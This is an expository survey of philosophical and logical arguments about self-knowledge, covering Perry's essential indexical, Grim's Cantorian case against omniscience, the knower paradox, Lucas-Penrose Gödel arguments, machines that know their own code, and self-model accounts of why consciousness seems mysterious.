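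In 1970, Henrich proposed that consciousness is a medium that belongs to nobody in particular, and that the self is an active principle that organises what appears in it. On this view, we are acquainted with ourselves without having to take ourselves as objects. But he soon saw that the account leaves out consciousness if the self is related only to its own organising activity, and that if the self is related to the medium instead, it is related to something other than itself. Later in the 1970s, he decided that every explanation of self-consciousness would be circular and that we have to accept self-consciousness as basic. He still thought that people can be certain that they are the subject of their experiences, but denied that they can learn from this what they are.

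Ernst Tugendhat thought this outcome showed the question was wrong. In his view, the puzzle arises only if we think of self-consciousness as a subject looking at an object that turns out to be itself. He proposed studying sentences instead. If Ernst says "I feel pain", his sentence is true under the same conditions as "He feels pain" said about him by someone else. The word "I" refers to a person whom others can identify, but Ernst doesn't use it to identify anyone. Sá Pereira accepts the diagnosis but argues that the puzzle returns. The two sentences report the same fact, but only the first guarantees that Ernst knows the fact is about him, and Tugendhat still has to explain that knowledge.

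### Self-reference without identification

In *Self-Reference and Self-Awareness* (1968), Sydney Shoemaker explained how the regress can stop. Some statements about oneself depend on identifying someone as oneself, and others don't. Suppose that after an accident a person sees a broken arm in a tangle of limbs and says, "My arm is broken." They may be right that an arm is broken but wrong about whose it is. Someone who says "I have a toothache" because they feel one can't make that mistake, since they don't first notice a toothache and then work out that it is theirs.

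Shoemaker called such statements immune to error through misidentification. Brinck explains in *Self-identification and self-reference* that, for Shoemaker, the immunity depends on how the speaker knows the statement is true. Someone who concludes from a dentist's chart that they have a bad tooth may have been given another patient's chart. The immunity covers only *who* the statement is about. A person who thinks they are angry may be frightened instead, but they can't have mistaken someone else's feeling for their own.

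The regress would follow if every self-ascription depended on an identification, but Shoemaker argues that some don't and that the others can rest on these. Simple devices show that this isn't paradoxical. A car's fuel gauge stores no description of the car, yet it measures the fuel in that car and no other because the manufacturer connected it to that car's tank. This doesn't make the car self-aware or explain what it is like to have a toothache, but it does show that a system can use information about itself without having to identify itself.

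Wittgenstein went further in his later work and denied that "I" refers to a particular person in sentences such as "I have a toothache", and Elizabeth Anscombe agreed. This view also stops the regress, but it makes it harder to explain why "I have a toothache" and "She has a toothache" can report the same fact.

### Perry's trail of sugar

No description can replace self-reference without identification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Self-Consciousness* (2017) distinguishes awareness of oneself *as* oneself from awareness of something that merely happens to be oneself, as when someone sees an old photograph of themselves without realising who is in it. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, showed how important this difference is.

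Perry followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each lap. Finally he realised he was the shopper, and he stopped to rearrange the sack in his cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but his behaviour changed when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

Indexicals are words such as "I", "now" and "here", whose reference depends on who uses them, when and where. Perry argued that the indexical is essential in cases like this, because the explanation fails without it. "I came to believe that John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry". Likewise, believing that the only bearded philosopher in the store was making a mess would explain why he stopped only if he also believed that he was that philosopher.

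Saying that Perry's belief was about him in particular doesn't explain why he checked his own cart. If he had seen himself in a mirror at the end of the aisle and taken the reflection for another shopper, he could have pointed and truly said "He is making a mess", but he would have sped up to catch the man. Treating "I am making a mess" as true for some people and false for others doesn't explain it either, because another shopper could believe that it was true for Perry without checking their own cart.

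One response is to accept that there are facts only one person can grasp. Perry admitted that he couldn't refute this, but he saw no need for it. He distinguished what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state, and we can expect them all to check their carts, although each has a belief about a different person. Anyone can be in that state, and anyone can believe that Perry is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it *by* being in that state.

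In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), Ruth Millikan argued that indexicals don't generally guide action as a pointing finger does when it helps us reach for a thing by showing where it is in relation to us. She also argued that the relations we have to take into account when we act are generally not the ones that indexicals depend on. On her view, a thought of oneself needs a special connection to one's own actions, which a mental name could have as well as a mental "I". Perry's *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) still maintains that some indexicals are essential in the sense he meant in 1979. But even if Millikan is right, a name that anyone could use to describe Perry isn't enough unless something connects it to his own hands and cart.

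### A complete description that doesn't say "this is you"

*On Knowing Who I Am* (Perry, 2023) retells Hector-Neri Castañeda's example of a soldier who performs heroic deeds in a battle and then loses his memory. He could read every document about the hero, and even become the leading authority on him, without realising that he is the hero. He would then have a detailed and accurate model of himself, but he wouldn't use it as a model of himself.

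Adding more to the description doesn't close the gap. Suppose two shoppers have the same complete description of everyone in the store, the same wish to avoid making a mess, and the same way of turning beliefs into actions. If nothing else differed, they would do the same thing. But only one should stop and check the cart. Whatever leads that shopper to stop can't be in the description, because the other shopper has the same description.

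The shopper can add the missing belief without contradiction, and then nothing further is missing, so this isn't a diagonal argument. The difficulty doesn't come from a lack of storage either, since the shoppers could have unlimited memories and still not know which of them was which.

The apparent regress continues only as long as we insist on replacing "I" with a description. Each description requires another belief, such as "I am John Perry" or "I am the bearded philosopher", which again contains "I". One belief that contains "I", or one suitable connection between the description and the shopper's actions, is enough to end the series.

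The missing information can also be very small. If a program has a library of 1,000 program texts, one of which is its own, ten bits are enough to pick out the right one, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A program built by Kleene's method doesn't need to search, because its instructions already use the text it reconstructs as its own. If 1,000 copies of that program are running, however, they all have the same text, so none can use it to work out which copy it is. The computer can give each copy a different number, but it has to do so separately for each one.

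## Whether any being could know all truths about itself

A system that knew its own program, present state, future acts and identity might still not know every truth about itself. Knowing every such truth is the most demanding kind of completeness, and the best-known argument against it covers all truths, not only truths about the knower. The philosopher Patrick Grim used Cantor's theorem in *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth* (1988) to argue that no being, not even God, could know everything.

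### Grim's argument

Suppose there is a set T of all truths, and let t be one of them, such as "snow is white".

1. Form every subset of T, from the empty set to T itself.
2. Each subset either contains t or doesn't. Whichever is the case is a truth about that subset.
3. Truths about different subsets are different truths, so there are at least as many truths as subsets.
4. By Cantor's theorem, every set has more subsets than members.
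5. So there are more truths than T has members, and T leaves some out.

If T had three members, it would have eight subsets and a truth about each, but it could contain at most three of those truths. Adding the rest would create new subsets, and so new truths.

Lampert and Waldrop, in *Grim Variations*, give a version that doesn't rely on Cantor's theorem. For each subset P of T, take the truth "every member of P is true". Let R be the set of these truths that don't belong to the subset they are about, and let r be the truth "every member of R is true". If r is in R, then by the definition of R it is not in R. If r is not in R, then it doesn't belong to the subset it is about, so it is in R. Both cases are contradictory, so T doesn't exist.

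Grim reasoned that what an omniscient being knew would form a set of all truths. No such set exists, so he concluded that there is no omniscient being. He claimed only that omniscience is impossible "within any logic we have", and he offered the argument for consideration rather than as a proof.

### Plantinga's replies

Grim debated the argument with the philosopher of religion Alvin Plantinga in letters they published as *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (1993). Plantinga was inclined to agree that there is no set of all truths, but he asked why omniscience needs one. On his definition, an omniscient being knows, for every proposition, whether it is true. We can say that every proposition is either true or not true without collecting them into a set. Similarly, as Catterson (2023) notes in *Truth without truths*, standard set theory proves statements about every set, even though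 it has no set of all sets.

Grim replied that logicians explain "every" using a set of things it applies to, and that his argument works without sets anyway. Take any property that supposedly belongs to all truths, and suppose that a rule pairs each thing that has it with a different property. Some of these things may lack their paired property. Lacking one's paired property is itself a property, and the rule can't pair anything with it without contradiction. There is also a truth about each property, so there are more truths than things with the original property.

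Plantinga questioned whether the property of lacking one's paired property always exists. If a rule paired every property with itself, this would be the property of not applying to oneself, which leads to Russell's paradox. He found it easier to give up such a property than the claim that every proposition is true or not true. Grim answered that "lacking one's paired property" states a condition even if it doesn't name a property. Since there is a truth about every condition, the argument can start again with conditions in place of properties.

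Plantinga also objected that the argument defeats itself, because "no proposition is about all propositions" is itself about all propositions. The argument's premises also have to be about all propositions, so if they were true, some of them wouldn't exist. Grim conceded that he couldn't state his conclusion in general, but proposed to apply the argument case by case. Whenever someone claimed that a particular being knew everything, he would show that the claimant's own beliefs implied a truth the being didn't know. Plantinga replied that each of these arguments would still need a premise about all propositions. In *The Being That Knew Too Much* (2000), Grim wrote that the possibility of self-defeat had given him the "gravest second thoughts" about his earlier work, though he still thought omniscience was impossible.

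Lembke (2012), in *Grim, Omniscience, and Cantor's Theorem*, makes the charge of self-refutation more precise. Grim concludes that no set contains all truths, which is a claim about all sets. If such a claim has a truth value only when the things it is about form a set, then Grim's conclusion has no truth value, because there is no set of all sets. Lembke adds that if Grim, by arguing case by case, avoids denying that there is a totality of truths, a believer in omniscience can still affirm that there is one.

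The first of these objections defeats Grim's claim that we can't talk about all truths. It doesn't affect the narrower result that no set contains all truths, because we can prove things about every set without a set of all sets. Lembke's second objection is too quick, because someone whose own beliefs lead to a contradiction has to give one of them up, whatever the critic is prepared to assert. But they could give up the belief that knowing all truths requires a set of them.

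### Whether truths form a definite collection

In *Grim's arguments against omniscience and indefinite extensibility*, Luna Cabañero (2012) argues that Grim's set argument depends on mathematical Platonism, the view that mathematical objects exist whether or not anyone thinks about them. He sketches an alternative based on indefinite extensibility. A collection is indefinitely extensible if, given any definite group of its members, we can specify another member outside that group. For example, given any list of truths, we can state a new truth about that list. On this view, the set argument may be inconclusive, because truths never form a complete collection that we could compare with its subsets.

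Grim and Nicholas Rescher later explored a similar idea, proposing collections called plena that have a separate member for each of their sub-collections. In *Problems with Omniscience*, Grim explains that accepting plena means giving up the law that every proposition is true or not true, the law that no proposition is both, or possibly both laws. Catterson adds that if the truths form a plenum, "God knows every truth" may have no definite truth value even if God exists.

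Catterson denies that truths come in countable units. Half a cup of water is still water, so the word "water" gives us no unit for counting. He argues that propositions are similar, because they represent the world roughly as pictures do, and each part of a picture depicts part of the scene. An omniscient being would then need only one perfectly accurate representation of all reality, in full detail.

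This would not help a finite being know itself, because its picture of itself would lead to the same regress as Royce's map of England.

### Truths about one being

Grim noted that his argument applies to any kind of truth, not just to all truths together, if truths about the membership of sets of such truths are also of that kind. Lampert and Waldrop show that a similar argument applies even to trivial truths such as "2 is identical to 2". For every set P of these truths, "P is identical to P" is another, so there is no set of all of them. Some theologians limit God's knowledge, for example by excluding people's future free choices, but this doesn't avoid the argument, since God would still know these trivial truths.

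Suppose there is a set S of all truths about one being, B. For any subset P of S, either B knows every member of P or B doesn't, and whichever holds is a truth about B. We use these truths instead of "t belongs to P" because that truth is about sets, not about B. Different subsets give different truths, so S would have at least as many members as subsets. Cantor's theorem rules this out, so there is no set of all truths about B.

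The same argument applies to a pebble. For every set P of truths about the pebble, it is true that the pebble is not identical to P. So there is no set of all truths about the pebble either, and the difficulty is not specific to self-knowledge.

If we count only truths about a system's internal state, the difficulty disappears. Three on-off switches have eight possible states, and a claim about their settings is true in some of these and false in the others, so there are 2⁸ = 256 different claims, counting equivalent ones as the same. In any state, 128 of them are true, and all 128 follow from the switch settings. A claim about a *set* of these truths is not itself about the switches, so Grim's construction doesn't apply.

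A superintelligent AI system, one far more capable than any human, cannot know itself fully if that means having a complete set of truths about itself. The same is true of the geologist and the pebble. The truths that the construction generates can also be trivial, such as the truth that the system is not identical to some set, and failing to note such a truth would not make people trust the system less.

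A finite system would run out of storage long before infinite sets mattered. Suppose it starts with ten truths about itself and adds one new truth for each set of them, for a total of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 new truths. Repeating this with only the new truths would add 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

The system doesn't have to store each truth separately, though. The rule "I am not identical to any set of truths" answers every question about whether the system is identical to a particular set. In the infinite version of the argument, no one could even ask about most of these truths, because an infinite set has more subsets than there are finite texts. If a model only has to answer questions, as in Minsky's definition, it doesn't need to include the truths no one could ask about.

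Catterson also considers the view that a truth exists only once someone has represented it, just as a statue exists only once someone has carved it. There would then never be infinitely many truths about a finite system for it to know. But without a mind that represents everything, the view makes complete self-knowledge too easy. A device that recorded only its own temperature would know every truth about itself, as long as nobody else thought about it.

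### A truth that others can know

A single sentence can limit what a being believes about itself more seriously than any of these sets. Grim calls his example the Divine Liar. Applied to a person called Ada, it is:

*Ada does not believe that this sentence is true.*

If Ada believes the sentence, it is false and she has a false belief. If she doesn't, it is true and she has missed a truth. So if the sentence is either true or false, Ada can't believe all truths about herself without also believing a falsehood. Bob can truly believe the sentence as long as Ada doesn't believe it. Unlike in the argument about the pebble, Ada is therefore at a disadvantage to other people in knowing about herself.

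### The knower paradox

Kaplan and Montague (1960), in *A paradox regained*, gave a related paradox about knowledge. They began with a puzzle in which a teacher announces a surprise examination, and, as Lindstrom and Rabinowicz (1988) describe it, reconstructed the puzzle as a variant of the paradox "this sentence is false". The central sentence, K, is:

*This sentence is known to be false.*

The contradiction takes three steps:

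1. Suppose K is true. Then someone knows that K is false. Whatever anyone knows is true, so K is false. This contradicts the supposition, so K is false.
2. We have just proved that K is false, using the principle that whatever anyone knows is true. If we know this principle, and we know what follows from things we know, then we know that K is false.
3. But K states that someone knows this. So K is true, which contradicts step 1.

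We can replace "known" with "known by Ada" to make the paradox about one being. Grim lists three assumptions about such a knower:

- If Ada knows something, it is true.
- Ada knows that this is so.
- If Ada knows A, and B follows from A, then Ada knows B.

Any formal system with enough arithmetic can refer to its own sentences by number and so construct a version of K. Adding the three assumptions to such a system produces a contradiction. According to *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar*, this result generalises Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth.

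### Which assumption to give up

Knowledge requires the first assumption, because nobody can know something false. The third is false of real people, who don't know everything that follows from what they know. But the proof about K is only a few lines long. A capable reasoner who knew the premises could follow it, so general limits on reasoning don't explain why Ada would fail to know its conclusion.

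We could instead restrict the word "known". Suppose that "known₀" applies only to sentences that don't mention knowledge, "known₁" also applies to sentences about what is known₀, and so on. The sentence "this sentence is known₀ to be false" mentions knowledge, so it can't be known₀ to be false. It is therefore false, and we can know₁ that it is false without contradiction. Grim points out that this solution also requires giving up omniscience. No single kind of knowledge covers every level, and if we introduced one, the paradox would return.

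Another proposal treats "it is known that" as attaching directly to a sentence, as "not" does, rather than to the sentence's name or number. This blocks the usual way of constructing K. Grim argues in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* that this change alone is not enough to escape the paradox.

Changing the logic may not be enough to avoid the problem either. Lampert and Waldrop give a version of the argument that doesn't assume every sentence is true or not true. It concerns a being B and the sentence C, "If B believes this sentence, then 0 = 1."

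1. B has no false beliefs, so if B believes C, then C is true.
2. If B believes C and C is true, then 0 = 1. So if B believes C, then 0 = 1.
3. This is exactly what C states, so we have proved C.
4. B believes everything that we can prove, so B believes C. Therefore 0 = 1.

Lampert and Waldrop go too far when they conclude that omniscience is paradoxical because it requires perfect logical reasoning, not because it requires knowing so much. The proof of C depends on the claim that B has no false beliefs, which is not a truth of logic. A perfect reasoner that didn't accept that claim about itself could follow every step without having to believe C.

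For this reason, the second of Grim's assumptions is the best one to give up. Ada may know only truths, and know everything that follows from them, without knowing that every sentence she knows is true. A program that proves theorems of arithmetic can be like this, because by Gödel's theorems it can't prove that all its theorems are true, even if they are.

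## Whether humans escape the limits that Gödel's theorems set on machines

Kurt Gödel published two incompleteness theorems in 1931. They apply to any consistent formal system F that includes basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers.

- **First incompleteness theorem:** there is a sentence of arithmetic that F can neither prove nor disprove.
- **Second incompleteness theorem:** F can't prove Con(F), the sentence of arithmetic that expresses F's consistency.

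To prove the first theorem, let G be the sentence from the diagonal argument that effectively means "this sentence is not provable in F". Suppose F proved G. Checking a proof is a calculation, so F would also prove "F proves G". But G means that F does not prove G, so F would have proved both a sentence and its negation. If F is consistent, it therefore doesn't prove G, which means G is true. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, notes that Gödel needed slightly more than consistency to show that F can't disprove G. Barkley Rosser later removed the extra assumption by using a different sentence.

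### What a system can prove about its own limits

The argument about G uses only facts about F's proofs, which F can express as arithmetic, so F can carry out the argument itself. *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995) points out that a sound F can prove that if F is consistent, then G is true.

The second theorem follows from this conditional. If F could prove Con(F), it could combine the two to prove G, which no consistent F can do. F can also carry out this argument, so it proves "if F is consistent, then F can't prove that F is consistent". F can therefore prove an exact statement of its own limit, but it can't prove the "if" part if it is consistent.

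A proof in F that F is consistent would be poor evidence of its consistency, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the claim that it is consistent. A consistent system can also wrongly prove that it is inconsistent. For example, if F is consistent, adding the false axiom "F is inconsistent" gives another consistent system, which proves its own inconsistency because it contains F.

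In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a stronger result about single sentences. Trusting F about a sentence S means accepting "if F proves S, then S is true". Löb's theorem states that F can prove this conditional only if it can prove S itself. The proof uses a sentence L that means "if F proves L, then S".

1. If F proves L, then F also proves "F proves L", by checking the proof. Together these give S. So if F proves L, F proves S, and F can follow this reasoning.
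2. F can also prove that S is true if F proves S. So F proves "if F proves L, then S".
3. That sentence is L. F has therefore proved L, and so it proves S.

The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where S is "0 = 1". A consistent F doesn't prove that 0 = 1, so it can't prove that a proof of "0 = 1" would be reliable. Proving that would amount to proving that no such proof exists. More generally, F can prove that its proofs of a sentence would be reliable only if it can already prove that sentence.

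A stronger system can often prove what F cannot. Koellner's example starts with Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Second-order arithmetic, which also covers sets of numbers, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Third-order arithmetic proves that second-order arithmetic is consistent, and so on, though no system in the series proves its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument against mechanism

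Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that people can always take the step that a machine can't. His argument runs as follows:

1. A machine has a fixed, finite set of kinds of operation and built-in assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes arithmetic, it has a sentence G that the machine can't produce as true.
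3. A person can follow Gödel's proof and see that G is true.
4. So no machine is a complete model of the human mind.

Lucas compares the dispute to a game. A mechanist, someone who thinks the mind is a machine, proposes a particular machine, and Lucas finds its sentence G. The mechanist can add G to the machine's assumptions, but the new machine has a new sentence of the same kind. Adding a rule that generates all these sentences doesn't help, because the machine with that rule is still one definite machine.

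Alan Turing had objected that a person can beat only one machine at a time in this way, not all machines at once. Lucas replied that a model of the mind would have to be some particular machine, so it is enough to show that each one fails. This is a good reply to Turing, but Lucas's argument has a problem in step 3.

Gödel's proof shows that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional too. As Stern also observes in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Lucas needs the further assumption that people can see that the system is consistent.

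Lucas tried to answer this objection by arguing that people's contradictions are mistakes, since we withdraw one of the claims when we notice the conflict, whereas an inconsistent system could prove any statement. He also thought that we can decide to be consistent, and that Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out informal arguments for our own consistency. But resolving to correct contradictions doesn't show that none remain. Lucas himself mentions that the ordinary idea of a set seemed sound until it led to a contradiction.

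It can also be very hard to tell whether someone else's system is consistent. Koellner considers adding the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture related to the prime numbers, to Peano arithmetic. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain calculation never finds a counterexample. If the calculation does find one, Peano arithmetic can prove that the hypothesis is false, so the enlarged system is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true. Anyone who could recognise the consistency of every consistent system could settle all problems of this type, which no program can do. Lucas can't assume that people have this ability, because it already implies that they exceed every machine.

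### Penrose's first argument

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He added that mathematicians don't accept results on the authority of obscure rules, because they can reduce each step of a proof to something obvious. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he used this idea to argue that we could recognise our own system as sound:

1. Suppose a formal system F captures every method mathematicians can use to establish truths.
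2. F consists of axioms and rules of inference.
3. Mathematicians wouldn't rely on methods they found doubtful, so they could see that the axioms are true and the rules valid.
4. They could therefore see that F is sound, and so that its sentence G is true.
5. F can't prove G, so F doesn't capture all their methods.

Chalmers objects to the second and third steps. F might be a simulation of an entire brain that takes a statement as input and eventually answers yes or no. We can convert any such program into axioms and rules that yield the statements it answers yes to, but the rules may be about as complicated as the program. A mathematician can check every line of a written proof without being able to check the billions of neurons in the brain she uses to do so.

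Penrose's argument does support the narrower conclusion that mathematicians don't use a method that they could know to be sound and that captures everything they can prove. They could still be using a sound method that they can't recognise as sound.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Penrose also concluded that consciousness must arise from quantum processes. Chalmers replies that this leaves consciousness unexplained, because it is no clearer why quantum processes should produce it than why computation should.

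### Penrose's revised argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that doesn't require inspecting F, and Penrose (1996) restated it in a reply to critics. In this argument, "I am F" means that F proves exactly what I can establish by mathematical reasoning.

1. Suppose that I am F. Whatever I can establish is true, so F is sound.
2. Let F′ be F with the added assumption "I am F". Since that assumption is true, F′ is sound too, and its Gödel sentence G′ is true.
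3. I have now established "if I am F, then G′ is true". Since F proves everything I can establish, F proves this conditional.
4. F′ includes both the conditional and the assumption "I am F", so F′ proves G′.
5. But no sound system proves its own Gödel sentence. So I am not F.

Chalmers considers this argument much better than Lucas's, because the soundness of F follows from the supposition. But he thinks the contradiction comes from a different premise than the one the argument rejects. A reasoner that is certain of its own consistency will contradict itself when it considers a first-person version of Grim's Divine Liar, the sentence D that means "I do not believe D". The reasoner can work out that believing D would make it inconsistent, because it would notice that it believed D. Since it is certain that it is consistent, it concludes that it doesn't believe D. But this is what D states,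 so the reasoner now believes D.

The contradiction resembles the knower paradox and doesn't depend on the reasoner being a machine, so it also undermines Lucas's claim that a mind could safely assert its own consistency if it weren't a machine. Chalmers concludes that we may be sound but can't know it with complete certainty.

Penrose replied that certainty about one's own soundness leads to no contradiction if it covers only a restricted class of statements, and he chose statements of the form "this computation never stops." An imaginary reasoner that asserts all and only the true statements of this form can consistently trust its assertions, because D is not a statement about whether a computation stops.

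Stern shows that a similar restriction would break the revised argument. He reconstructs it using the principles that whatever an ideal mathematician can prove is true, and that the mathematician can prove anything we derive. John Myhill and Richard Montague had already shown that these principles are inconsistent when they apply to all sentences. If they apply only to sentences of arithmetic, they don't cover "I am F", which is a claim about the mathematician's abilities. Penrose then can't infer the soundness of F′ from that of F, or conclude that F proves the conditional in step 3.

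Penrose's argument also needs a notion of truth that applies to sentences that themselves mention truth. The familiar way to avoid paradox is to exclude such sentences. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro concludes that if Penrose's notion of truth is unrestricted, as it seems to be, his premises are inconsistent.

In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner proves that Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK, a system that lets "true" and "provable" apply to sentences containing those words while avoiding the paradoxes. *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2022) finds that the argument supports a weaker conclusion, that the mind knows at least one true non-arithmetical statement that the matching formal system can't derive. Stern constructs a theory of truth in which Penrose's general strategy works, but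 he rejects the result as implausible because it depends on a pathological feature of that theory.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself claimed less than Lucas and Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind exceeds every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that the mind can never solve by any proof, or both.

Let K be the set of arithmetic sentences that an ideal human mathematician could prove, and assume that they are all true. If no formal system proves exactly the sentences in K, then the mind exceeds every machine. If some system F does, then F is sound, and by the first incompleteness theorem there is a true sentence that F can't prove. The mathematician can't prove that sentence, because F proves everything in K, and the mathematician can't disprove it, because everything in K is true.

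Gödel believed that the mind exceeds every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable. He pointed to our ability to find new axioms, but according to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), he admitted that he had no convincing argument for either belief. He also allowed that some machine might match the mind without anyone being able to know with mathematical certainty that everything it produces is correct. In that case, he said, we would mistake our inability to understand ourselves for inexhaustibility.

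The ideal mathematician has unlimited time and memory and makes no mistakes. Koellner notes that, on the usual assumptions, this mathematician knows logical truths with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. A real person proves only finitely many theorems in a lifetime, and a program can print any finite list. So even if the mind exceeded every machine in Gödel's sense, we couldn't establish this from a record of what people have actually proved.

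### Knowing that one is a machine and knowing which one

In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), the philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew a different lesson from Lucas's argument. If I am a machine, he concluded, I can't know which one. William Reinhardt made this precise in the 1980s by distinguishing three claims:

- There is a program that produces exactly what I can know.
- I know that there is such a program.
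- There is a particular program that I know to be the one.

I can know that a crowd has an oldest member without knowing who it is. In the same way, I might know that I am some program without knowing which one.

Reinhardt assumed an idealized knower that knows all the truths of logic, the axioms of arithmetic, and everything that follows from what it knows. Whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it, and it also knows that everything it knows is true. Reinhardt proved that the third claim contradicts these assumptions. If the knower knows that it is program e and that everything it knows is true, then it knows that program e produces only truths and is therefore consistent. Since program e produces everything the knower knows, it produces a statement of its own consistency, which is impossible by the second incompleteness theorem.

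Reinhardt also proved that the first claim is consistent with the same assumptions and conjectured that the second is too. Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in 2000. Koellner adds a notion of truth to Reinhardt's framework and shows that Gödel's disjunction is provable there. He concludes that no argument from these assumptions alone can show that the mind exceeds every machine. He thinks the assumptions cover everything Lucas and Penrose explicitly assumed in their early arguments.

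### A machine that knows its own code

Reinhardt's contradiction requires the knower to know that everything it knows is true. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, dropped that requirement and constructed a machine that knows exactly which program it is. The construction has four steps:

1. For each number n, write a list of axioms. The list includes the axioms of arithmetic, most of Reinhardt's assumptions about knowledge, and statements that together mean "I know a sentence exactly when program n lists it". It also includes the claim that the machine knows each of these axioms.
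2. Write a program that lists everything that follows from these axioms. Its text depends on n, so call it program f(n).
3. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is some n for which program n and program f(n) list the same sentences.
4. For that n, let the machine know exactly what follows from the axioms. Program n lists exactly those sentences, so the machine is right that it is program n.

Alexander also proves that the other axioms are true of this machine, so everything it knows is true. But the machine doesn't know this general fact about itself, and if it did, Reinhardt's contradiction would return.

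The results fit together as follows:

| What a truthful machine knows about itself | Is it possible? |
|---|---|
| Which program it is, and that everything it knows is true | No (Reinhardt) |
| That it is some program, and that everything it knows is true | Yes (Carlson) |
| Which program it is, but not that everything it knows is true | Yes (Alexander) |

Carlson's result was much harder to prove than Alexander's because Carlson's machines had to know that they were truthful, as *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) explains.

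Alexander reports that a set of numbered machines can all know one another's exact code, while each also knows that the lower-numbered machines are truthful. With two machines, the higher one can guarantee the lower one's truthfulness, but neither can guarantee its own. Alexander also found that no such set exists if every machine has another below it and the machines also know some basic facts about infinite orderings.

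### Why programs can still print their own code

Reinhardt's theorem is compatible with the existence of quines, because a quine only has to reproduce its text, which involves no claim that the output is true. Alexander used the same recursion theorem that gives a program access to its own text to give his machine knowledge of its own code.

A theorem-proving program that reconstructs its own text in this way can prove by calculation what it does in its first thousand steps, or that it has already proved a particular theorem. But to prove its own consistency, it would have to show that it never derives a contradiction, however long it runs.

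The slogan that a machine can't know which machine it is therefore holds only for a machine that is also certain of its own truthfulness. The same condition applies to people. If neuroscientists one day gave a mathematician a program that matched her reasoning, she could have good evidence both that it was hers and that it was reliable. The theorems would only prevent her from knowing both with mathematical certainty.

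## Incomplete self-models as an explanation of why consciousness seems mysterious

Many people can't see how a pain, or the way red looks, could be nothing more than activity in the brain. The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why brain processes come with experience at all. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) posed the meta-problem, which is to explain why people think there is a hard problem. It concerns what people say and judge, so psychologists and neuroscientists can study it like any other behaviour. Chalmers asks for an explanation that doesn't mention consciousness, since otherwise we might have to solve the hard problem first.

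One proposal is that consciousness seems mysterious because our self-models leave out the mechanisms that produce our mental states. Suppose a robot with a camera recognises a green block. Its self-model contains the single entry "I am seeing green", without the millions of light readings or the calculations that led to it. The robot can say that it believes a green block is there because it sees one, but it can't say how it knows that it sees one. It also can't say what seeing green consists of, because its self-model doesn't break the entry into parts. It might conclude that seeing green is something simple and inner that nobody could explain, and nothing in its self-model would make it doubt this.

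### Minsky, Metzinger and Graziano

Minsky proposed an early version of this idea in 1965. A person can use their self-model to answer how tall they are, but to answer what *kind* of thing they are, they need a further model that describes the self-model. Minsky thought the self-model has two rough parts, one for the body as a physical object and one for goals, meanings and social life. When people say that they have a mind as well as a body, they are describing this division. Their attempts to say more become confused because the two parts overlap in complicated ways.

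Minsky's account of free will depends more directly on missing information. When we ask how our minds work, we recognise rules in some areas and none in others. We resent the idea that laws control us, and chance would be no better, so we fill the gaps in our model of ourselves with a "will". We can't say anything definite about this will, because whenever we notice a regularity in our behaviour, we move it to the part of the model that follows rules. Minsky expected intelligent machines to be as confused and stubborn about consciousness and free will as people are. Minsky (1984) also criticised the picture of the self as "a pure, uncomplicated entity" with well-defined wishes.

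In *Being No One* (2003), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger explained why such a model would be convincing. He calls a representation transparent if the system using it can't recognise it as a representation, much as someone looking through a clean window sees the garden and not the glass. We can attend to the contents of our self-model but not to the earlier processing that produced it, so we seem to be in direct contact with a self. Metzinger holds that there is no self, only the model, whereas Schopenhauer thought the subject exists but can never be an object. As Chalmers notes, Metzinger's account explains mistaken beliefs about the self, but not beliefs about experience.

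The neuroscientist Michael Graziano applied the idea to awareness. Attention is a complicated process in which signals in the brain compete for processing. According to his attention schema theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of this process to help control it, much as it keeps a model of the body to help control movement. The model of attention leaves out the neurons and the competition, and depicts a person who is simply aware of things. On this theory, when people say they are aware of an apple, they are reporting what the model contains.

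Chalmers finds the general idea promising but makes two criticisms. Graziano sometimes says the model depicts awareness as "ethereal" without really explaining why it would. Awareness also seems to cover everything we perceive, including things we aren't attending to, so Chalmers thinks it is more likely a simplified model of perception in general.

### Could the self-model have included the mechanism?

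If evolution left the mechanism out of our self-model to save effort, a different history or designer could have included it. A stronger version of the proposal holds that no system's self-model could include it, because of a regress or diagonal argument. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gives reasons for both versions in *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, a chapter of his book *Mind and Mechanism*.

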